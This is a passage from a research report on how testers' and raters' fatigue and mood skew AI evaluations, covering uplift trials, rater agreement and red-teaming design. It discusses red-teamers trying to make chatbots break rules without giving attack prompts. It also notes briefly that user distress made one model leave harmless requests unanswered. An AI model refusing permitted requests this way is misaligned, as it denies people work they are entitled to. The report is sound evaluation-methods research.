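Some developers refused to take part, and between 30% and 50% of those who did said they had left out tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and twenty without, explaining, "I will feel so painful if the task is decided as AI-disallowed." Another compared working without AI to walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber.

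Random assignment can't correct for tasks that developers withhold, because it happens after they have submitted their tasks. Suppose a developer has 100 tasks of equal length, and AI would save 10% of the time on half of them and 50% on the other half, for an average of 30%. If the developer withholds 30 of the tasks that AI would speed up most, the average saving on the remaining 70 is about 21%. The trial would fairly measure the saving on those 70 tasks but understate the saving across all 100.

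Reluctance to work without AI also affected whether developers finished tasks after assignment. Some were less likely to finish a task if they couldn't use AI, and one finished none of those tasks. If people abandon the slowest tasks when they have to work unaided, the unaided tasks they do finish look quick, and AI seems to save less time than it does. Because the assigned condition affects which results get counted, even a comparison among submitted tasks is unfair.

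METR believes its estimates are probably too low for these reasons, but nobody knows by how much. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) reanalysed the data using assumed values for the missing tasks and developers. When those values were deliberately chosen to favour AI, the overall speedup rose from about 6% to about 20%. This increase is a rough guide to how much developers' reluctance could have lowered the measured speedup, not an estimate of the true effect.

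It is also unclear how much of the reluctance was emotional. Avoiding twenty hours of work that a tool could do in two is sensible in any mood. METR attributes the change mostly to developers' higher expectations of AI. It had also cut their pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made them less willing to do tedious work. Because pay and expectations changed together, the two trials can't show how much each contributed.

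METR is considering several new designs. Shorter, more intensive experiments with higher pay might persuade more developers to follow the rules. Assigning each developer to use AI for everything or for nothing would stop them from withholding individual tasks, but even more developers might refuse to join, and the estimate would be less precise. METR could also choose the tasks itself. Developers then couldn't avoid the work they dread doing without AI, but if that dread made them put in less effort, AI would look more helpful than it is.

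## How much do the raters' own fatigue and mood change the scores?

Hiding which group or model produced a piece of work keeps raters from favouring one side, but they can still tire. The best evidence that marks shift as raters work through a pile comes from universities and language tests. Studies of people who rate text for AI research mostly report how much the raters disagree, which can have several causes besides fatigue.

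### What low agreement can mean

Suppose two raters each mark the same 100 chatbot replies as harmful or harmless.

| | Rater 2: harmful | Rater 2: harmless | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rater 1: harmful | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| Rater 1: harmless | 10 | 60 | 70 |
| Total | 30 | 70 | 100 |

They agree on 80 replies, but two people marking at random would also agree on some. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

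κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ),

where *p*ₒ is the observed share of agreement and *p*ₑ the share expected by chance. Each rater calls 30% of the replies harmful, so by chance both would say "harmful" 9% of the time (0.3 × 0.3) and "harmless" 49% of the time (0.7 × 0.7). That makes *p*ₑ 0.58 and kappa 0.22/0.42, or about 0.52. Fleiss's kappa extends the idea to more than two raters. Krippendorff's alpha, which also copes with missing ratings and ordered scales, reads much the same way.

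Any of three causes could have produced this table. One rater may always count insults as harmful while the other always counts bad medical advice, with ten replies of each kind in the pile. This is a stable difference between raters, and it would be the same on any day. Or the raters may drift apart, agreeing on the first 50 replies before one gets tired and misjudges 20 of the rest, ten in each direction. Or 40 replies may be so borderline that each rater is effectively choosing at random, in which case they will disagree on about 20 of them however fresh they are.

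Kappa is 0.52 in all these cases. To tell them apart, an evaluator needs to know when each rater marked each reply, and needs the same person to mark some replies twice. Raters with fixed standards will repeat their earlier marks, while raters who guess at random on borderline replies will contradict themselves on about half of those. A rater whose standards drifted will mostly contradict the marks they made late.

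High agreement can hide fatigue as well. If both raters stop reading a response after the first paragraph, they will miss the same harmful content at the end and agree on the wrong score.

### Three annotators over seven batches

Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, recorded the time of every label that three students gave to 3,565 tweets in Setswana, a southern African language. The students labelled each tweet positive, negative, neutral, mixed or indeterminate. Agreement, measured by a version of kappa that treats every label as equally likely by chance, fell from 0.92 in the first of seven batches to 0.60 in the last. With five labels, this means pairs of students agreed on about 94% of tweets in the first batch and 68% in the last. The figure for the whole dataset, 0.76, counts as "excellent" by a common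 convention and does not show the decline.

The students also began to give the same label several times in a row. The average run of identical labels grew from about 1.4 or 1.5 in training to between 1.7 and 1.9 in the last two batches, most clearly for two of the three. Abdulmumin and colleagues interpret this as labelling on autopilot. But runs also get longer when the mix of labels changes. An annotator who gives 60% of tweets one label, 30% another and 10% a third, in random order, will produce runs with an average length of

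1 / (1 − 0.6² − 0.3² − 0.1²) ≈ 1.85.

If the late batches simply contained more neutral tweets, careful students would have produced longer runs too.

Speed was a poor sign of fatigue. The typical gap between labels shrank from about 20 seconds in training to under nine, but most of that drop came before agreement fell. Tweets that the students labelled quickly were no more disputed than the others.

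The best predictor of agreement was how close together in time the students labelled a tweet. Kappa was 0.98 for the 901 tweets that all three labelled within a minute of each other, and 0.65 for those they labelled more than a day apart. Abdulmumin and colleagues suggest that people who work at the same time have similar energy and read borderline cases alike. Or the students may have been sitting together and talking, even though the software hid their labels from each other. In the later batches, they worked at different times because of deadlines and exams. The study did not measure how tired they were, so fatigue, exam pressure and the loss of a shared routine could each explain the decline in agreement.

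### Seven readers with different tastes

In another study, raters agreed barely more than they would have by chance, and fatigue probably had little to do with their disagreement. For *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), seven students chose the better short story in each of 60 pairs written by AI models. One story in each pair came from a "reasoning" model, trained to work through a problem before answering, and the other from a model without that training. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 when agreement is at chance level, averaged 0.07. Overall, the students preferred the reasoning model's story 55.2% of the time, but individual rates ranged from 36.7% to 80%.

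The median time per pair ranged from 108 seconds for the fastest student to 418 for the slowest, and no student's pace changed much over the task. Removing the fastest student changed the results by only 0.2 to 1.9 percentage points, depending on the question, and removing any one student changed them by at most 4.1 points.

This shows that the fastest student hardly affected the result, but it doesn't show that they read carefully. Removing a student who tossed a coin for every pair would have moved the 55.2% by less than one point, because that student would have chosen the reasoning model about half the time. The steady pace isn't strong evidence of attention either, since speed revealed little about the Setswana students.

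The workload is a better reason to doubt that fatigue mattered much. At those speeds, 60 pairs take roughly two to seven hours, and the students had a week. In a survey afterwards, four students reported no fatigue. Of the other three, one thought fatigue would have changed their choices and two said "maybe".

The paper argues that the students valued different things in a story. Most were consistent, in that their overall choice tended to match their choice on at least one specific quality, such as engagement. But someone who picks a favourite at a glance and ticks it for every question would look consistent too. No student read the same story twice, so the data can't show whether the students had firm but different tastes or chose almost arbitrarily between two equally good stories.

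### Examiners over a long shift

Studies of examiners are larger, and some measure accuracy as well as agreement. Ling, Mollaun and Xi (2014), in *A study on the impact of fatigue on human raters*, compared four work schedules that differed in shift length and in how long raters worked without a break. Under these schedules, 72 raters scored about 14,000 recorded answers from the speaking section of TOEFL, an English test. For 5,446 of the answers, a correct score already existed, so the researchers could count errors.

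Accuracy was high overall, but raters on shorter shifts or sessions were on average more accurate, more consistent and more productive. The best results came from a six-hour shift divided into three two-hour sessions, so breaks may matter as much as total hours.

The largest study, *30 Million Canvas Grading Records Reveal Widespread Sequential Bias* (Pei, Wang and Li, 2023), comes from a US university and found that the later a piece of work was graded, the lower its score tended to be. Comments on later work were also more negative and less polite. A Georgetown University blog post about the research, *unintended consequences of order of grading*, puts the difference at 3 to 4 points out of 100.

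Canvas, the online system the graders used, lists students by surname. Some graders worked through the list backwards, from Z to A, and gave lower scores to students with early surnames. This is evidence against the possibility that students with late surnames handed in worse work. Pei and colleagues also controlled for students' previous grades.

The order effect therefore looks real, but fatigue is only one possible explanation. Graders may get better at spotting mistakes as they go, or may compare each piece with the good ones they have just read. Pei and colleagues argue that grading quality fell, citing more frequent complaints from students whose work was graded later. But students with lower grades have more reason to complain, whether or not the grades are right.

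A much smaller study found the opposite effect. Mahshanian and Shahnazari (2020), in *The effect of raters fatigue on scoring EFL writing tasks*, had four experienced teachers of English mark the same 28 essays in a three-hour session. Two marked the essays in reverse order, so an essay that came late for one pair came early for the other. The teachers gave higher scores to the last 12 essays they marked than to the first 16, and the highest scores to the last four. They also wrote fewer comments towards the end. Tired teachers may give better marks because they no longer have the energy to find and explain faults.

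There were only four teachers, so this could reflect their habits rather than a general rule. The earlier studies that Mahshanian and Shahnazari review conflict with each other. In one, three raters who marked essays on a computer for four hours said they were tired, but their scores showed no effect of fatigue.

Evaluators can't correct for tiredness by adding a few points to late marks, because they don't know in advance whether tired raters will be harsher or more lenient. If raters marked all of model A's answers before model B's, a shift like the one in the Canvas records could make one model look 3 or 4 points worse than the other, even if they were equally good. That is larger than most of the effects of tone on accuracy, though marks and accuracy aren't directly comparable. Shuffling the two models' answers together would turn most of this bias into random noise.

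### Little direct evidence on mood

The evidence on mood is thin, and most of it concerns teachers. *The influence of the emotions of non-university teachers* describes an experiment that put teachers into a joyful, sad, angry or neutral state and had them mark a student's essay. Joyful teachers gave higher scores than sad or angry ones. If the same holds for safety ratings, a cheerful rater would let more borderline replies pass and make a model look safer. But the teachers all marked the same essay, and the effect might differ for another.

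Schwab, in a German-language study from Munich, calls earlier findings on mood and marking mixed. Those experiments induced moods by means unrelated to the marking. Schwab instead studied emotions that arise from the marking itself, using neat or messy handwriting to evoke joy, anger or boredom in 73 trainee teachers. The same distinction applies to AI evaluation. A rater who is angry about traffic brings that anger to every model's answers, while a rater annoyed by one model's rambling replies will mostly mark down that model. Rambling then lowers the score by annoying the rater, and whether that effect should count depends on whether the evaluation is meant to cover readability.

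Mood seems especially likely to affect judgements of offensiveness, since these depend partly on how a text makes the rater feel. But researchers rarely have the data to check. *Who and What?* (2026), a study of why people label offensive and hateful language differently, lists mood and short distractions among the factors that may not be practical to measure reliably. It also doesn't account for the order of the items or for how often annotators contradict themselves.

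Some research assumes the effects of mood and fatigue instead of measuring them. In *Improving Annotator Selection in Active Learning*, Mortágua (2025) tested software that assigns each item to an annotator based partly on their mood and fatigue. The software reduced labelling errors, but the annotators were simulated. Each lost 2% of their accuracy (4% in a second version) after 50 labels and again after every 20 more. Mortágua chose these values because the literature offered no measured ones.

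In the simulation, each point of mood on a ten-point scale changed annotators' accuracy by another 6%. That figure is a cautious estimate based on studies of how happiness affects productivity, mostly experiments in which people added up numbers. The software chose annotators using the same rules that determined their errors, so it is unsurprising that the software helped. The simulation shows that such a system could be useful if mood affects accuracy this much, but it is not evidence that mood does.

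### Stable differences in safety ratings

Raters' demographics can affect scores more than their mood or fatigue on the day. Early evidence came from DICES, a dataset of safety ratings released in 2023 to study how diverse raters judge AI conversations. *STAR* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2024) cites it among several studies that link judgements of harmful content to raters' race, gender or region.

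In their own study, at Google DeepMind, 225 red-teamers produced 8,360 conversations with a chatbot. Some of them had instructions to make it produce hate speech or stereotypes about a particular group, defined by race, gender or both. Raters who belonged to the targeted group said that the chatbot had broken the hate speech rule in 50% of cases, compared with 41% for other raters. For stereotypes the rates were 44% and 41%, a difference that could be chance. (The paper also gives a combined rate for raters outside the group, as 39% in one place and 30% in another. Neither fits, because both of the separate rates are 41%.)

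The raters' written explanations suggest why their scores differed. Members of the targeted group more often objected to indirect references and "positive" stereotypes. Other raters were more likely to give the chatbot credit for a refusal or disclaimer, but also more likely to object when it failed to challenge a user's prejudice. These differences have little to do with tiredness, so longer breaks wouldn't remove them.

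Across all the rules, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.50. Some of the disagreement between raters came from unclear instructions, for instance about whether a fictional story containing stereotypes breaks the rule. Weidinger and colleagues treat much of the rest as useful information about whom a reply would offend. But this disagreement also makes the effect of fatigue harder to isolate. If the evening shift happens to include more people from the targeted groups, late ratings will look stricter even if nobody is tired.

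### Long or cheerful answers

Raters can also reward a model's style. A model can gain points by padding its answers if raters like long ones, or by sounding friendly if they like cheerful ones. Fatigue could make this worse, because judging an answer by its length or warmth is quicker than checking its facts. The warm models that made more errors in Ibrahim and colleagues' experiments might then score well with raters who are too tired to notice the errors.

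The story study shows how hard it is to measure a preference for length. Over all 60 pairs, students tended to prefer the model that wrote less (*r* = −0.34), but this correlation came from mixing two model families. DeepSeek's reasoning model wrote longer stories than its counterpart and was less popular, while OpenAI's wrote shorter ones and was more popular. Within each family, longer stories did slightly better (*r* = 0.24 for DeepSeek and 0.19 for OpenAI), though neither result was significant. With only 20 DeepSeek pairs, the 95% interval for that family's correlation runs from about −0.23 to 0.62, so the students may have had a fairly strong preference for length or none. The researchers also aimed for stories of 400 to 600 words, which limited the room for padding.

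Sentence length was more clearly associated with students' preferences. They tended to prefer the model that wrote shorter sentences (*r* = −0.59), mainly in the OpenAI pairs. They may have liked the shorter sentences themselves, or other qualities that came with them.

AI graders don't get tired, but they can have stronger preferences than people. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* also had a set of language models score the stories, and they favoured the reasoning model in 98.3% of pairs. Like the human raters, they gave higher scores to stories with short sentences. Sentence length can't fully explain their preference, because the two DeepSeek models wrote sentences of almost equal length and the AI graders still chose the reasoning model in 19 of 20 pairs.

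To test directly whether fatigue changes how raters respond to style, researchers could show them the same answer in a plain and a cheerful version, or a short and a padded one, at different points in a shift. If raters preferred the cheerful or padded version more strongly towards the end, tiredness would be changing what they reward as well as how accurately they mark.

### Testers who rate their own sessions

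When testers mark their own conversations, as the KAIST red-teamers did, the same mood can affect both the conversation and the mark. Suppose rested testers get a chatbot to break a rule in 30% of attempts, and tired testers in only 20% because they give up sooner. Suppose also that rested people notice 90% of the failures in the conversations they mark, and tired people 75%. If other people mark the conversations and are tired half the time, they notice 82.5% of the failures on average.

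| | Tester marks own attempts | Someone else marks them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rested tester | 27.0% | 24.8% |
| Tired tester | 15.0% | 16.5% |
| Difference | 12.0 points | 8.3 points |

With equal numbers of rested and tired testers, the overall failure rate is almost the same either way, at 21.0% and 20.6%, so an evaluator who looks only at the total would see no problem with self-marking. But self-marking can distort comparisons between models. If two models were equally safe, but the rested testers all had model A and the tired ones all had model B, self-marking would make B look 12 points safer, instead of about 8.

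The two effects can also offset each other. An angry tester might give up early and so find fewer failures, but might also count every rude phrase as a failure. The final figure could then look normal even though both the conversations and the marks were unusual.

In Weidinger and colleagues' study, red-teamers first recorded whether they thought the chatbot had broken the rule. Two other people then rated the conversation on a four-point scale and gave their reasons. If their ratings were at least two points apart, a third person read both sets of reasons and added another rating. At least 198 of the 313 participants both red-teamed and rated, but nobody saw the same conversation twice. A participant's fatigue or bad mood could therefore affect their own attacks and their ratings of other people's attacks, but not both for the same conversation.

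Comparing testers' marks with those of outside raters can help show whether mood affects the testers' judgement. If frustrated testers report many more failures than outside raters find in the same conversations, while calm testers and outside raters mostly agree, frustration is probably affecting the testers' marks. But outside raters can also be wrong. A tester may recognise an insult to their own group that an outside rater reads as harmless, which is a reason to choose outside raters who share the relevant experience.

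## How should an evaluation protocol control for user affect?

Before choosing controls, evaluators have to decide whether the score should describe a typical user's experience or the most that anyone can make the model do. A shop testing a customer service chatbot needs testers who are about as hurried, bored and annoyed as its customers. A company checking whether anyone can get dangerous instructions out of its model needs rested, skilled and persistent testers, because a real attacker can rest and try again the next day.

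The choice also affects which figure to report. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga et al., 2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological capabilities, uses the mean score to describe a model's typical behaviour and the maximum to indicate its most concerning output. Fatigue affects the two differently. If one of ten testers is exhausted and scores 20 points lower, the mean falls by two points. The maximum stays the same unless that tester would have found the worst failure when rested, in which case the evaluation misses it.

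*What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, first recommends stating the intent of an evaluation and its context of use. A team that skips this step could run sessions with bored volunteers and later present the small number of failures as evidence that the model resists attack.

### Mood ratings before and after sessions

Rating testers' moods shows whether one model got more sessions with tired testers and lets the evaluator adjust for that, but it doesn't stop mood from affecting scores through testers' wording, conduct and judgement. Only the rating from before the session is safe for these purposes, because a later one partly reflects the model's effect on the tester. The later rating is still worth collecting as a separate result, since it shows how the model left people feeling.

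Asking testers to rate how tired, frustrated and bored they are, each from 0 to 10, is enough for most evaluations. If this takes a minute before and a minute after a two-hour session, it uses less than 2% of the time.

Adjusting for these ratings does little to make a randomised comparison more precise. If a rating taken beforehand correlates with the score at *r*, the adjustment multiplies the unexplained variance by 1 − *r*². In the earlier example, frustration accounted for about 4% of the variance, so adjusting for even a perfect measure of it would shrink the standard error by only 2%. The ratings are more useful for showing whether chance or poor scheduling has left the comparison unbalanced.

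### Order, time of day and shared testers

Randomising the order of the models stops tiredness and practice from systematically favouring one of them, whether they act through wording, conduct or judgement. Balancing the orders works even better in a small evaluation. Four testers could try four models in these orders:

| Tester | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | A | B | D | C |
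| 2 | B | C | A | D |
| 3 | C | D | B | A |
| 4 | D | A | C | B |

Each model appears once in every position and directly follows each of the others once. This spreads after-effects more evenly than the fixed alternation in Zhang and colleagues' biology study did. Time of day should be balanced too, so a tester who tries one model in the morning and another in the afternoon should swap them the next day. This makes scheduling harder, because every model has to be available throughout and the team can't finish testing the old model before the new one arrives.

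Having the same testers try every model removes their stable differences in skill and patience from the comparison. But the mood that one model causes can carry over to the next. Suppose model A irritates testers so much that they give scores 4 points lower in their next session, while model B has no such effect. If half the testers try B after A, B's average falls by 2 points and A's doesn't change. Balancing the order therefore only halves the error that would come from always testing A first. Leaving a day between models may help. The evaluator can also check the result using only each tester's scores for the first model they tried, although that comparison is much less precise.

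Some trials can't use the same testers both with and without an AI system. For example, people who have learned to grow cells with the system's help can't unlearn it before trying without that help.

### Fixed questions in several tones

With a fixed question set, the evaluator can measure how user affect changes scores through wording by asking each question in several tones and reporting both the average score and the spread. Each tone needs several different sentences so that the effect of one particular sentence isn't mistaken for an effect of tone. One of the tones should be emotionally neutral, with sentences of similar length to the others.

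With 500 questions, four tones and three sentences per tone, each model has to answer 6,000 prompts. This takes computing time but none of the testers' time. Rewording the questions themselves comes closer to what a bad mood does to people's writing, but someone has to check that each version still matches the answer key. At one minute per question, checking three new versions of all 500 questions takes 25 hours.

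To estimate a typical user's experience, the evaluator weights each tone by how often real users adopt it. To estimate the worst case, the evaluator finds the tone that produces the most failures and retests it on new questions, because the worst of several noisy scores tends to exaggerate the problem. The evaluator can use simulated users to vary tone over a whole conversation, but not to measure how often tired people behave that way.

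### When testers stop

A stopping rule limits how much testers' moods affect their conduct. For a worst-case test, the rule could be 40 attempts per tester on each model, spread over several sessions. The rule shouldn't depend on success, since stopping at the first success inflates the success rate.

Nobody has established the best length for a red-teaming session. Most participants in the KAIST study found 45 minutes too short, and the TOEFL raters did best in two-hour stretches, so a limit between those two lengths is a reasonable starting point. The limit may cut testers off when an idea is starting to work, so they should be able to note the idea down and return to it the next day.

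Bored testers can also fill a quota with near-copies of one failed attack. If testers label the idea behind each attempt, the evaluator can count distinct ideas as well as messages. Testers must be free to stop if the material distresses them, and the record should show whether they stopped because of distress or because they ran out of time or ideas.

A test of typical use needs a looser stopping rule, because giving up is part of what the evaluator wants to observe. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, ran a pilot called ARIA 0.1 in which field testers used chatbots to plan meals and trips or look up television series. NIST told them to continue until they felt they had the information they needed. An evaluator can record when and why such sessions end without making testers stay longer than a customer would.

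### Hidden model names and separate raters

Hiding the models' names and using the same interface for all of them keeps testers' hopes for a particular model from affecting how they behave and mark. This takes some engineering, and testers may still recognise a model by its style. Asking them afterwards to guess which model they used gives a rough check on this. With two models, 20 testers guessing at random would make at least 15 correct guesses only about 2% of the time. An uplift trial can hide which of two models participants have, but participants will know whether they have a model at all.

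Someone other than the tester should mark each conversation, so that one person's bad mood doesn't affect both the attack and its score. The raters should see the conversations in random order, without model names, and mark a few of them twice so that the evaluator can detect whether their standards are drifting.

Having outside raters mark the conversations is probably the most time-consuming control. McCaslin and colleagues give an invented example of good reporting in which graders spend an average of 8 minutes on each question. At that speed, two raters who each marked 1,200 conversations would need 320 hours in total. Outside raters may also miss things that the tester understood, so it is worth keeping the tester's comments and hiding them from the raters until they have finished.

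AI graders are cheaper and don't tire, but they have their own biases. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) warns particularly against running statistical tests on AI graders' raw scores, and offers methods for combining them with human marks. For example, people could mark a random sample of conversations, and the evaluator could use the differences between their marks and the AI grader's scores to correct the latter. The sample has to include conversations with every model, because the grader may favour one of them.

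### A mixed model for the results

A mixed model is a statistical model that estimates the effects of interest alongside the random variation between testers, questions and sessions. For two AI models, two tones and a yes-or-no result, it could be

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *b*₀ + *b*₁*M* + *b*₂*T* + *b*₃*MT* + tester + tester-by-model + item + session.

Here *p* is the chance of success, and the left side is its log-odds, a scale on which 50% is zero. *M* is 0 for the current model and 1 for the new one, and *T* is 0 for a neutral tone and 1 for an irritated one. The constant *b*₀ sets the current model's success rate with neutral messages, *b*₁ is the new model's advantage with neutral messages, and *b*₂ is the effect of irritation on the current model. The interaction, *b*₃, is how much the effect of irritation differs between the models.

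Suppose *b*₀ is 0, *b*₁ is 0.4, *b*₂ is −0.85 and *b*₃ is −0.4. For an average tester, item and session, the current model then succeeds 50% of the time with neutral messages and 30% with irritated ones. The new model succeeds 60% of the time with neutral messages and 30% with irritated ones, so irritated users gain nothing from the upgrade. Without the interaction, the new model would succeed 39% of the time with irritated messages.

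The other four terms are random differences with an average of zero, and the analysis estimates how large each kind tends to be:

- The tester term covers how skilled and patient each person is with either model.
- The tester-by-model term covers the fact that some people get on better with one model than the other.
- The item term covers the difficulty of each question or scenario.
- The session term covers whatever affects a whole sitting, such as a headache or a software crash.

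The session term captures some effects of unmeasured mood, because a tester's bad mood one afternoon lowers all the results from that afternoon. Each tester needs at least two sessions with each model to separate the session term from the tester-by-model term. Military testers face a similar problem with real operators in the field. According to Mobility Engineering Technology's *The Purpose of Mixed-Effects Models in Test and Evaluation*, mixed models can account for day-to-day deviations in performance and still let the results apply beyond the few days of testing.

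If testers write their own messages, the evaluator can replace *T* with each tester's pre-session frustration. That makes *b*₂ harder to interpret, because testers who arrive frustrated may also differ from the others in skill.

*What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) uses a simpler model of this kind, with an interaction between two features of the test set-up and a random term for each prompt. It reports the effects on yes-or-no results as odds ratios. Reports should give success rates alongside odds ratios, because the same change in log-odds can correspond to different changes in percentage points. A drop of 0.85 in log-odds lowers a 50% success rate to 30%, but a 90% rate only to 79%. An analysis can therefore find no interaction between model and irritation on the log-odds scale even though irritation lowers one model's success rate by nearly twice as many points as another's.

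Interactions also require much more data than overall advantages. The evaluator estimates one model's overall advantage by comparing two halves of the data, but estimates the interaction by comparing two differences, each between two quarters of the data. For *n* independent results with variance *s*², the variance of the estimate is 4*s*²/*n* for the overall advantage and 16*s*²/*n* for the interaction. Detecting an interaction of the same size therefore takes four times as many results, which is also the rule of thumb in *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*.

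The uplift studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with practitioners had a median of 110 participants. If half the people in a trial of that size were frustrated, evenly split between the groups, the trial would have an 80% chance of detecting a change in the benefit of AI only if frustration changed it by about one standard deviation of the scores. Most trials of this size therefore can't show whether AI helps frustrated people less.

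### Twenty shared testers or forty separate ones

Suppose an evaluator compares two models, and each tester runs 30 trials on each model. Testers' success rates have a standard deviation of 10 points, and the tester-by-model differences have a standard deviation of 4 points. Single trials vary around those rates with a standard deviation of 45 points, as yes-or-no results do when about 28% or 72% of trials succeed.

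In one design, 40 people each test one model, 20 per model. In the other, 20 people test both. Both designs use 1,200 trials. The standard error of the difference between the models is

separate groups: √[2 × (10² + 4² + 45²/30) / 20] ≈ 4.3 points

shared testers: √[2 × (4² + 45²/30) / 20] ≈ 2.9 points.

The 10² term disappears from the second line because a patient tester is patient with both models. The 95% margin of error falls from about 8.4 points to 5.7, with half as many people. Matching this with separate groups would take 88 testers. With only 20 testers, ten per model and 60 trials each, the standard error would be 5.5 points, and even unlimited trials would leave it above 3.4 points.

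The gain from sharing testers depends on how much they differ. If their standard deviation were 2 points instead of 10, separate groups would give a standard error of just under 3.0, practically the same as with shared testers, and would avoid any carry-over of mood. Sharing testers therefore makes most sense for open-ended work such as red-teaming, where people differ widely.

Even the better design has limited power. If the models truly differed by 6 points, it would miss the difference about half the time. (These calculations leave out items. If both models face the same items, their general difficulty cancels in the same way as testers' patience.)

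### Where existing guidance leaves affect out

Much official guidance on AI evaluation covers tests without human testers. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced a draft in January 2026 for automated benchmarks only, with guidance on other kinds of evaluation to follow. *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models*, from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, excludes red-teaming and human uplift studies. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) also excludes red-teaming. Testers' moods can affect scores in more ways in red-teaming and uplift studies than in any other kind of evaluation.

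NIST's statistical guidance has a similar gap. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) recommends stating the assumptions behind a score and shows how mixed models can help. It illustrates the method with data from 22 language models on three benchmarks. NIST's summary, *New Report*, distinguishes accuracy on the questions in a benchmark from accuracy on all similar questions.

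NIST's analysis divides the variation in scores into differences between questions and inconsistency on the same question. The models averaged about 83% on both word problems about simple tables and a task about judging logical arguments. On the table problems, they were more consistent on each question but varied more between questions. A similar analysis could separate differences between testers from inconsistency within each tester, but only if it included a term for testers, which NIST's lacks because automated benchmarks have no human testers.

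STREAM includes more about people. Its 28 criteria include the number and qualifications of human graders, whether they knew whose answers they were grading, and how well they agreed. For full marks, evaluators have to describe how rigorously they tried to get past a model's safeguards, for instance by reporting the time spent. McCaslin and colleagues warn that graders with too little time may mark superficially. But the checklist doesn't mention the mood or fatigue of graders or testers, and McCaslin and colleagues don't consider it sufficient for red-teaming or uplift studies.

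The 33 guidelines in *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* come closest to covering affect. Researchers who follow them measure participants' motivation and confidence before random assignment, log active and idle time, report the setting and timing, check for effects of task order and monitor whether raters' standards drift. They also record possible psychological harms in both groups. The paper also lists threats such as control participants who become discouraged or who try harder to prove a point.

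None of the 33 guidelines requires researchers to track mood, frustration or fatigue during a trial. A team could follow all of them and still not know whether one group had become more frustrated by the eighth week. Nobody has yet tested the guidelines as a set or shown that following them improves research.

An evaluation like NIST's ARIA pilot could easily record how testers feel before they start. After each scenario, the pilot's red-teamers reported how many attacks they had tried, how many had succeeded, and how much effort it took to produce a violation, from 1 to 5. Either a resistant chatbot or a tired tester could lead to a 5, and asking about tiredness before the scenario would help tell them apart. Field testers rated their satisfaction with the information and their experience of the application, also only afterwards.

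Practitioners don't seem to have made affect a priority either. Paskov and colleagues grouped the problems their interviewees raised into nine challenges, which include participants' expectations but not mood or fatigue. Feffer and colleagues found 13 ways red-teaming instructions vary, including time limits and incentives but not testers' condition, and argue that reports should disclose the instructions as part of the method. A conference poster on AI Village's website describes interviews with 17 red-teaming practitioners, who agreed that reports should cover the threat model, the methods, the harms found and information that helps fix them. Testers' fatigue could count under methods, but the poster's summary doesn't mention it.

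### Cost, realism and the burden of questionnaires

For many fixed question sets, the effects of user affect are too small to justify the work of controlling for them. Most effects of tone on accuracy are a point or two, while a score of 70% on a 500-question test already has a margin of error of about four points either way. Running the test in four tones makes sense mainly when a decision depends on a narrow gap in scores or a few critical questions.

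The objection is weaker for safety evaluations and for human testers. User distress made one model four times as likely to leave harmless requests unanswered, and a red-teamer who stops early can miss a failure. Shuffling the order, hiding the names and counting the attempts are among the most useful controls. They take little time, and a team that can't afford outside raters can still do all three.

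Controlling for mood need not make a test less realistic, even though real users are often tired and cross. Randomising the order of models leaves testers as tired as before but spreads the tired sessions evenly across models. Rest breaks and minimum numbers of attempts do change how people behave, so they belong in worst-case tests, not in tests of typical use.

Blinding can reduce realism too. Customers usually know which company's chatbot they are using, and their trust or suspicion affects how they use it. Evaluators may have good reason to show the name if they want to predict customers' experience, but they should hide it if they want to know whether the new model is better than the old one.

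A realistic mix of moods is also harder to obtain than the objection assumes. Even if the evaluator doesn't try to influence their moods, volunteers may be more patient or more bored than customers. The evaluator needs evidence from real use, such as how often customers repeat a request or leave without an answer, and can then weight the test sessions to match.

Asking testers about their mood may make them notice frustration they would have ignored, or lead them to guess what the study is about. Asking the same questions in every session prevents this from affecting only one model, but the questions may still change how testers behave with both. An evaluator can check for this by leaving out the questions before a random half of the sessions. With 600 trials in each half and the standard deviation of 45 points used above, the margin of error would be at least 5 points, so the check would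 detect only a large effect.

Testers may also hide their tiredness if they think a manager will read the answers. They will probably answer more honestly if they can skip a question and if nobody who decides on their pay or future work sees the ratings. Where even three questions are too many, a log of session times, breaks and technical problems is a partial substitute. It would show if one model got all the late sessions, though not how the testers felt.

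### Two proposed protocols

The two protocols below are proposals based on the evidence and calculations above. No standards body has adopted them, and nobody has tested either as a whole. The smaller one is for a team with about four testers and two models, and the fuller one is for 20 or more testers.

| Step | Minimum | Fuller |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Target | Write down whether the score describes typical use or the most the model can be made to do | Also write down the expected mix of users' moods, or the effort a real attacker could make |
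| Schedule | Every tester tries both models, at the same hour on different days, and half start with each | Balanced orders, random times of day and at least two sessions per tester with each model |
| Mood | Ratings of tiredness, frustration and boredom before and after each session | The same ratings, plus PANAS with its fatigue words at the start of each day |
| Wording | The same instructions and background facts for everyone, with all messages saved | Also a fixed question set in several tones, including flat sentences of equal length |
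| Stopping | A set number of attempts and a limit of two hours per session, with the reason for stopping | Also a log of idle time and distinct ideas, and a later session for unfinished ones |
| Blinding | Hide the models' names | Also ask testers to guess which model they had |
| Rating | A colleague marks the conversations in random order | Two outside raters mark each conversation, and some appear twice |
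| Analysis | Calculate each tester's difference between the models, then average the differences | Fit a mixed model chosen before testing begins |

For a test of typical use, the team should recruit people who resemble real users and let them quit when they like. For a worst-case test, it should choose skilled and persistent testers, give the most successful ones extra time, and report the total hours along with the worst failure. If it also reports a success rate, it should exclude attempts made during the extra time, because they would give the most successful testers too much weight.

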